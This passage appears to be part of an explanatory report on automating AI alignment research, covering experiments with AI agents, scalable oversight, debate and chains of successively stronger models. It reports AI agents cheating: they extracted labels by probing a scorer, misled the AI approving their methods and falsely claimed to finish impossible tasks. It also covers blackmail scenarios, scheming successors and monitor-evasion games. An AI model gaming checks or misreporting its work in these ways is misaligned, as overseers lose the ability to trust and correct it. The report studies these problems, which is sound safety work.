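One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, checks whether each of the teacher's labels fits patterns already in the larger model. If the larger model represents two examples as similar but the teacher labelled them differently, one of the labels is probably wrong. The method discards the half of the examples whose labels fit worst and trains on the rest. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", although they found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive.

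The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks and models. The best one also worked for checking mathematics and computer code, but another worked only for the mathematics. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. The team suspects it did not draw out the model's knowledge well enough, but also says that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

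The agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could ignore the teacher. They also bypassed the teacher by running the computer code to see whether it worked. On some test questions, they extracted the correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the system.

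### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) studied misbehaviour itself rather than supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
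| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading |
| Power seeking | Does harm, or secretly acquires things, for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
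| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four AI "librarians" surveyed the research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the survey and the other agents' results, choose a method, and write a short paper describing it before seeing that method's results, so that it could not change its explanation afterwards. A second AI read the code and rejected the method if it used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent spent about half an hour training a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and a separate program scored the model.

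The ban on copying from a stronger model matters because an agent could otherwise have trained the small model to imitate Claude, and the experiment would have shown little about how to align a model when there is no better one to imitate. Most methods trained the small model on its own answers.

The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result the method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the appropriate root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only the easiest one.

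According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also seem to have learned from earlier work and from each other. In repeat runs on sycophancy, removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, and stopping the agents from reading each other's results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each comparison rests on single runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable.

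To check that the models hadn't merely learned to do well on the benchmarks, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top method improved on the original model's hidden score for all ten failures. Methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The team also tested the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might lead another to misbehave, talks to it over several turns and grades the worst thing it does. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation.

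Petri is the cleaner test, because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. The hidden benchmarks also measure only a limited kind of transfer, since each is designed to test for the same cause of misbehaviour in a new setting. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms of deception, and a fix for one may not help with the other. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not transfer even to the same cause in a new setting.

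The models also became worse at following precise instructions after the fixes for all ten failures, although Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". For five of the ten, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. The fixes passed the capability check because it used only 200 questions on instruction-following and could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops might be chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't. General knowledge stayed level or improved for eight of the ten.

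### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team turned each idea into code, trained the same small models and scored the results the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

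This result is weaker evidence for AI than it seems, because the human researchers had one try and never saw a result, while the agents had about 150 scored tries at each failure. Taking the best of many noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so any method that did both would have won.

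Anthropic's headline comparison exaggerates the difference further. On deception, it compares the 85% of the gap that Claude closed with the 20% that people closed. The 20% is the average for ideas from six researchers, while the 85% is the average of the best results from several automated runs. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea.

The two leading ideas against deception were also similar. Both trained the model on its own honest answers so that it would answer the same way under pressure as when asked plainly. The agent's version added many refinements, such as paired examples that taught the model to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. This suggests that the agents gained more from testing and adjusting than from new ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used essentially the same published technique.

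Human advice did not help much either. The agents got similar results in 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had earlier found that agents did much better when each started with a different broad direction, because otherwise they concentrated on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues saw no such benefit from giving five agents different human ideas, perhaps because their agents began with a survey that already covered much of what a researcher would suggest.

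The result is still important. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model usage, at the study's estimate of $4 an hour each. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200. Trying 150 ideas for less than the cost of one day of a researcher's work is a real advantage, even if most are ordinary. Chen and colleagues see the experiment as support for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them.

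### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Future researchers will often have to align a model that is more capable than they are. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's pre-release process. Sonnet could create training data but could not invent new training methods. It had to work on all ten failures together, and the team rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests.

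Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Tülu 3, an open-weight model with a published training recipe, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

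The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the audit whose score Sonnet was trying to raise. Anthropic's full training has to address far more than ten failures, so a nearly equal score does not mean that 2,400 examples could replace it. The two models are also close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can help align a slightly better successor, but it provides little evidence about a much better one.

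The team also looked for cheating in the main experiments. An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, agents built training data that imitated the tests, and in 8 they tried to mislead the AI that approved their methods. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. These figures cover only the cheating that the monitor caught, and undetected errors are a separate problem.

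### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Both experiments gave the agents crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success and which Wen and colleagues call "outcome-gradable". A fuzzy task has no such test, and experts may disagree about the result even after studying it. For example, closing the gap on a deception benchmark is a crisp task, but it is fuzzy work to decide whether the benchmark captures the kinds of deception that matter, or what else might go wrong with a model that nobody has built yet.

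People did much of the fuzzy work in the August study before the agents started. They chose the ten failures. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 questions and 25 model answers to check that the marking was correct and that the questions provoked the behaviour being tested. The agents then had a reliable measure of success, which they would lack for a failure too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

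Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, offers a more detailed division:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments, for instance to find which training methods raise a given score.
- **Conceptual research** works out what people should be aiming for, how to get there and how to measure it. It relies on theory and judgement.
- **Direct work** makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data for examples that might teach it to cheat.

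Both teams' main experiments are empirical research. Sonnet's work on Opus is closer to direct work, since it was meant to improve a particular model. Neither team automated conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research because it requires a different kind of ability and is often the hardest part, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments.

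The division affects how much credit automated research deserves. Empirical alignment research needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so Cotton-Barratt expects AI to learn to do both without a push from safety researchers. There will then be plenty of AI labour to improve whatever people decide to measure, which will make good measurements more valuable and bad ones more dangerous. Developers might know good ways to train a model before they can tell how well aligned it is. In that case, choosing whatever scores highest on an alignment test could give worse results than following their best judgement about training.

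Wen and colleagues expect a similar shift, in which the bottleneck in alignment research moves from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without exploiting them. If so, automated research will remove much of the human work, but these experiments provide the least evidence about the part that remains.

### The case for starting with experiments

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts that conceptual research is harder to automate but argues that developers don't have to automate everything at once. Their first goal should be AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP", a term from Jan Leike based on the "minimum viable product" a start-up builds first. Like Leike, Carlsmith expects building one to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence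 directly. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, which could then help with the remaining work.

The argument for starting with empirical work rests on how well people can check different kinds of research. Much capabilities research only has to improve a number. In ordinary science, people check whether the data fit the hypothesis and whether new predictions come true. In philosophy and forecasting about the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether the argument is right, and their record of reaching agreement is much worse. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, so people should be able to judge it fairly well when AI does it.

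AI could then use experiments to improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, agents could plant hidden faults in thousands of arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help a human judge find them. The agents could score each kind clearly because they would know where the faults were. A judge could then use the best kind on an argument whose faults nobody knows. The experiment by Wen and colleagues has the same structure. Correct labels existed, but the agents were not supposed to see them, and a method that works without those labels might also work where no correct labels exist.

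The last step is the difficult one. Planted faults may be easier to find than an AI's honest mistakes, and much easier to find than its deliberate ones. When Wen and colleagues tried even a small step of this kind, from small models to Claude Sonnet 4, the method brought no clear benefit. Carlsmith recognises the general problem and doubts, for example, that AI assistance could enable untrained people to judge new work in string theory. An AI might also hold back good research or sabotage it. Carlsmith warns, too, that the whole plan could fail simply because companies gave it too little time, computing power or staff.

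Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and worked on the experiment by Wen and colleagues, also argues that safety work doesn't have to succeed all at once. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, researchers can find its faults, correct them and use it to work on the next, and the trial with Sonnet and Opus is one step in that process.

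This argument is strong if faults appear early and the corrections carry over to the next model. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher at Redwood Research, told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He has also written that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from the failures. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, fear there will be too little time to learn this way.

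A correction can also make the next failure harder to see. A developer who has trained a model to pass a safety test cannot learn much from giving it the same test again. Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, as Mazeika feared. He thinks that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed remedies.

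### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Most hopes for automated research depend on alignment training that generalises, meaning it improves behaviour in situations unlike those in the training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that it can. The research mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

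The obvious approach, training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations like the test, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's explanation of its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But the models trained on situations like the test did not improve on separate audits of their behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

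They did better with training that looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the model gives a careful answer. The model only advises on the choice and doesn't face it itself. This training lowered misbehaviour on the test just as much with one twenty-eighth of the text, and also improved behaviour on a broader audit. Claude wrote the examples and then revised each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without that final revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this is direct alignment work, and an AI did much of it.

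The rate of blackmail also fell, from 65% to 19%, when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that training on such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Two models went through identical alignment training but adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about their intended character. The same training method can therefore give good results on one model and poor results on another.

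Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their findings, Jack Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic and studies what happens inside models (interpretability), gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved much of their effort to present-day safety work, partly to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

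The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over well, after trying many that did not. Lindsey describes what often happens across Anthropic's models. Lindsey's account is the better guide to how much to expect from a typical fix, because it is more recent and covers newer models that have misbehaved in real incidents. The earlier work still matters because it shows that a fix does not have to be narrow.

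An automated researcher will look for training methods that generalise only if its score rewards generalisation. If agents had judged their work by the blackmail test alone, training on the large set of test-like examples would have looked about as good as training on ethical advice, although only the advice also did well on the broader audit. Hidden benchmarks and audits with invented situations make that mistake less likely, but they don't yet cover what happens later in a model's development. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but this further training was also meant to make the model less harmful. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as programming.

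## Who can check safety work done by an AI?

After automated researchers score their training methods, someone still has to decide what the scores mean and whether the resulting model is safe to release. If people cannot follow the research well enough to decide, they will have to ask an AI, and they will need a reason to believe its answer.

### The circularity objection

Critics of the delegation version say it is circular. Companies want AI to do safety research because nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI trustworthy, but they can rely on the research only if the AI that did it is already trustworthy. Transformer calls this a "chicken and egg problem".

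Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can train a system to solve a problem if they can recognise a solution, but that if they can't, the system learns to exploit their mistakes. He gave an example in the discussion of Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), an essay on handing safety research over to AI. He imagined a foundation that is convinced advanced AI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong, but the judges always reward essays that say there is even less to worry about. An AI trained on the judges' decisions would learn to write reassuring essays. More training would make the essays more persuasive, but it would not teach the AI to tell the foundation that its forecast was groundless.

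Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate work by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. They often rely on the process when they cannot judge the work. A reader who can't follow string theory may still trust a textbook on it because its authors have a good reputation and other physicists reviewed it. Most judgements combine both methods. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because few people could invent one like it. A superintelligent suspect could invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

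Scientists who review a colleague's paper usually know that the colleague was trying to get the right answer, but they have less reason to assume this about an AI. When AISI asked models about their cheating in its tests, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but it warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research.

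The objection matters mainly for fuzzy tasks, where the only available check may be somebody's opinion. With crisp tasks, people can check the result without trusting whoever produced it.

### A chain of successive models

The usual answer is to proceed in small steps. People first vet a model weak enough for them to understand. That model helps them vet a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next, and so on.

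Clymer described one way this could work. Developers first build an AI that can do what an excellent human researcher would do in three months. Several copies then build and check an AI that can do six months' worth of work, and later steps extend this to years and then decades. At each step, the checkers only have to judge an AI slightly more capable than they are. Clymer thought ten copies of the three-month AI could probably tell whether the six-month AI was as competent as it should be.

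Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer agreed that the people at the start would lose control along the way and could not stop the last system from misbehaving. But he argued that they could still trust it to behave well, because a trustworthy predecessor had built and checked it.

Small errors could still add up. If each step has a 90% chance of success and nobody repairs earlier mistakes, a chain of ten steps succeeds only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Clymer hopes the models would notice and correct successors that start to drift, perhaps by keeping a population of models that tend to fail in different ways. Without such repairs, faults could also get worse along the chain. Transformer compares this to the telephone game, with "check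 your work carefully" perhaps turning into "make your work look carefully checked".

The first step is the only one in which people have no trusted AI to help them. They have to establish for themselves that the first model is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. A scheming model could approve a successor that shares its goal. Clymer considers ruling this out the main problem that people still have to solve. Another participant in the discussion asked what a developer should do after catching a model scheming, since training it to stop may only teach it to scheme better. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the scheming had stopped, but agreed that this would be tricky and require some paranoia.

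In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues wrote in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that misalignment in current models was often easy to catch. But in December, AISI reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, assume that the first step succeeds. They call the first model Agent 0 and suppose that it is not scheming. They argue that the chain could still end with the release of a dangerous model that everyone involved believes is safe.

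At each step, people and the current model study the next one and estimate, from all the evidence, how likely it is to be safe to deploy. This estimate is called an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues define it more narrowly as the probability that the new model is not scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If researchers give each of a hundred models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 should be safe. If the new model will do safety research, the assessment also has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge that research.

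A scheming model could sabotage this process. Researchers could also fail to find a way to align the next model, but they would know they had failed and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a third possibility, that the research contains serious errors nobody notices.

Ordinary training can produce such errors even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If human reviewers are consistently wrong about some kind of question, a model that learns from their approval will learn the same mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning also discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they can lose reward for doing so.

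Errors are especially likely because nobody can measure alignment directly. People most want to know how a powerful model will behave when it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but they can't safely give it one to find out. They rely instead on proxies, such as honesty tests, invented scenarios, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much each proxy reveals about how the powerful model would behave.

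This judgement is a particularly difficult fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. On other tasks, experts can be wrong together for a long time. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Later work exposed that mistake, but if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the company may release the model before anyone finds the error.

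People have already delegated to AI a good deal of research that involves small judgements. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of how AI systems learn to fool AI judges, reports that one person proposed the hypotheses, designed each stage and reviewed its results. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code, calculated the statistics, checked the references and drafted the text. They also read individual answers from the models under study, including 300 to check the software that processed them. Each stage's plan had a digital fingerprint, made before the experiment ran, so that any later change could be detected. This precaution is useful, but it cannot show whether the agents understood what they read.

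Human researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that mistakes in AI research will be harder to find:

- Training favours research that reviewers approve of. It removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the ones that remain are mostly errors they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
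- Copies of one model share the same training, so a mistake in one study is likely to appear in others.
- AI can produce far more research than people can read carefully, with more hidden connections between the results.
- Aligning a superhuman system may require arguments that no human can follow, and then no human reviewer could find the error in them.

These are predictions rather than measurements, but current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. This was easy to catch because the testers knew that any claim of success had to be false. Researchers working on an open problem don't know in advance whether it has a solution, so they can't rule out a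 claim of success in the same way.

The problem will grow if AI systems start to design their own measures of alignment. People designed the scores that Anthropic's automated researchers tried to raise. If an AI designs a flawed score and other agents then spend months trying to raise it, the flaw will affect everything they produce.

### Why five passed tests may not be enough

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because the studies may not be independent.

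Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a new model is misaligned, and they give it five tests. An aligned model always passes, and a misaligned model passes each test 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model has only a 0.032% chance of passing all five (0.2^5 = 0.00032). The new model passes them all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the remaining chance that it is misaligned:

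(0.3 × 0.00032) / (0.3 × 0.00032 + 0.7) ≈ 0.00014

That is about 0.014%, or roughly 1 in 7,300.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five tests have the same blind spot, which would let any misaligned model pass. They might all assume, for instance, that the model cannot tell a test from real use. If there is no shared blind spot, the tests are independent as before. A misaligned model's chance of passing all five is now about 10.03% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032), so the calculation becomes:

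(0.3 × 0.1003) / (0.3 × 0.1003 + 0.7) ≈ 0.041

The remaining risk is about 4%, 300 times higher than before. Running 50 tests of the same kind would leave it at about 4%, because they would all share the blind spot. Adding one test without the blind spot to the original five would lower the risk to about 0.9%, even if a misaligned model could pass that test 20% of the time.

The 10% figure is invented for this example, and nobody would know the true figure in a real assessment. The result depends almost entirely on it, and passing more of the same tests doesn't help estimate it.

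Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Such connections can be hard to see, and they can change suddenly, for example if a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies assumed models lacked. An AI could choose a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

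AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. People are likely to rely more on AI judges as models improve, while agreement between those judges becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

Evidence is mixed on whether using models from several companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more errors in common, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The results may differ because the earlier study relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, while the later one looked at which of two answers a judge preferred. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*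 proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that often err together, which corrects only for shared errors that someone has already observed.

### Setting AI systems against each other

Scalable oversight tries to improve judgements of an AI's work. One of the best-known methods is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides which is right. If one debater presents a long calculation with a mistake in line 212, the other can point to that line, so the judge only has to check that line.

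Encouraging but modest evidence suggests that debate between AIs helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which could be true or false.

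With two options, 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% under a weighted vote. But when panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer changed its mind more often than a minority with the wrong one. The reverse was true in more diverse panels.

A chain of successive models would rely increasingly on AI judges, and reading debates had mixed effects on these judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although this drop could be due to chance.

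*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible explanation for why debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one in some cases but not others. In the paper's experiments, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them.

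Where debate helped, the main benefit was that judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This is the more important error to reduce, because approving a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A single independent critique takes far fewer resources than a full debate. In a simpler example of the same effect, Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified immediately when asked.

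Weak judges may do better if the two AI systems cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which the systems work through their disagreements step by step. With one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. But if both systems make the same mistake, they will have no disagreement about it to resolve.

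Developers can also use debate during training to decide which answers to reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared this with ordinary training on feedback from an AI judge. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. They also cite work in which debate training improved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker judge.

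Even a reliable debate would be hard to apply to an overall safety assessment. One false step defeats a chain of deductions, so a judge can concentrate on that step. But a safety assessment rests on many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method shows how to combine them. Some of the smaller questions within an assessment also lack clear answers. A judge might have to decide, for instance, how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one.

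The main alternative is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't. An AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then design better ones. But to find out whether the skill had carried over, somebody would have to judge the new tests, which is the kind of checking people couldn't do in the first place.

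### How large a gap can oversight cover?

The chain of models works only if each overseer is close enough in ability to the system it checks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a gap in ability matters. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to detect or stop misconduct by a "Houdini".

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player will beat another. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, the formula is:

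P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game, so Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They modelled skill at each game as a line with two flat ends. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless, as a toddler is at chess. Above a higher level, further ability makes no difference, as when two perfect players play noughts and crosses. Between those levels, skill rises steadily with general ability, at a rate that depends on the game and on which side the model plays.

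Finally, they estimated how well a chain of overseers would do. They divided the total gap in general ability into equal steps, multiplied together the chances of success at each step, and chose the number of steps that gave the best result. The table shows the estimates for a total gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
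|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. Engels and colleagues found that success generally falls further as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI grows.

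Dividing the chain into more, smaller steps made it safer when the Guard's skill rose faster with general ability than the Houdini's, as it did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In games that strongly favoured the Houdini, a single step was safest because each extra step was another chance to fail.

The estimates are also less certain than they look. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the results. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid working backdoors better. The games were much simpler than real oversight, the Houdinis misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, and the models are now old. Engels and colleagues present the work as a first step towards numerical safety standards like those for aircraft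 and nuclear reactors, and their method is more useful than these percentages.

### Checking without trust

Checking work is often easier than producing it. A person who could not solve a difficult sudoku can still check a completed one in a minute, whoever filled it in. Human reviewers could also check the work of an AI that matches the best human experts, which is Carlsmith's first goal, though experts still disagree about which existing conceptual research is good. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but produce work that is harder to criticise. Checking therefore has to improve as fast as the work becomes harder to check.

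Researchers can measure whether methods for checking an AI's safety work succeed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI to find them. They also suggest using problems that an expert can judge but a beginner cannot, to measure how much a method helps the beginner. Neither test would cover arguments that no human expert can judge, but both could reveal that a method fails on easier ones.

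People can check some work without having to trust its author. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. Bowkis and colleagues list convincing but false proofs among the errors that current models make, and a proof checker would reject them. The same approach can establish some facts about software security. It removes doubt about the reasoning, but people still have to decide whether the theorem describes what they care about. "This program never shares a password" can be a precise statement about code, but nobody has an agreed way to express "this model will not deceive its users" as a statement about billions of parameters. Even so, Clymer thinks that later AI systems may find formally verified ways to pass safety on to more capable ones.

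Human research is also far from perfect. Transformer describes a 2006 paper that helped to establish the theory that a particular protein causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, but scientists cited it thousands of times, and it influenced the field for nearly 20 years. The few hundred people who work on AI safety also share assumptions. An AI doing safety research could therefore be unreliable and still be an improvement, especially if it made different mistakes from the people it worked with.

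A chain of AI models could go as far wrong in months as Alzheimer's research did at the speed of human experiments. Carlsmith notes that a mistake in capabilities research usually wastes a training run, and the company can try again. But a mistake in assessing the safety of a powerful model might leave no one able to correct it.

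## Does AI help defenders more than criminals?

An AI system can pass every alignment check and still help a criminal. LeCun and Andreessen answer that defenders will have AI too, and LeCun expects them to have more of it. But a thief breaking into a hospital's computers may need only one flaw, while the hospital and its suppliers have to deal with all of them. AI could help both sides and still leave the hospital worse off.

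### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Scholars of war first used the term "offence-defence balance" to compare the cost of capturing territory with the cost of holding it. If an invader needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change just because both sides spend more. Their example is the Maginot Line, the forts France built along part of its eastern border. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and Germany's extra forces would have been less useful.

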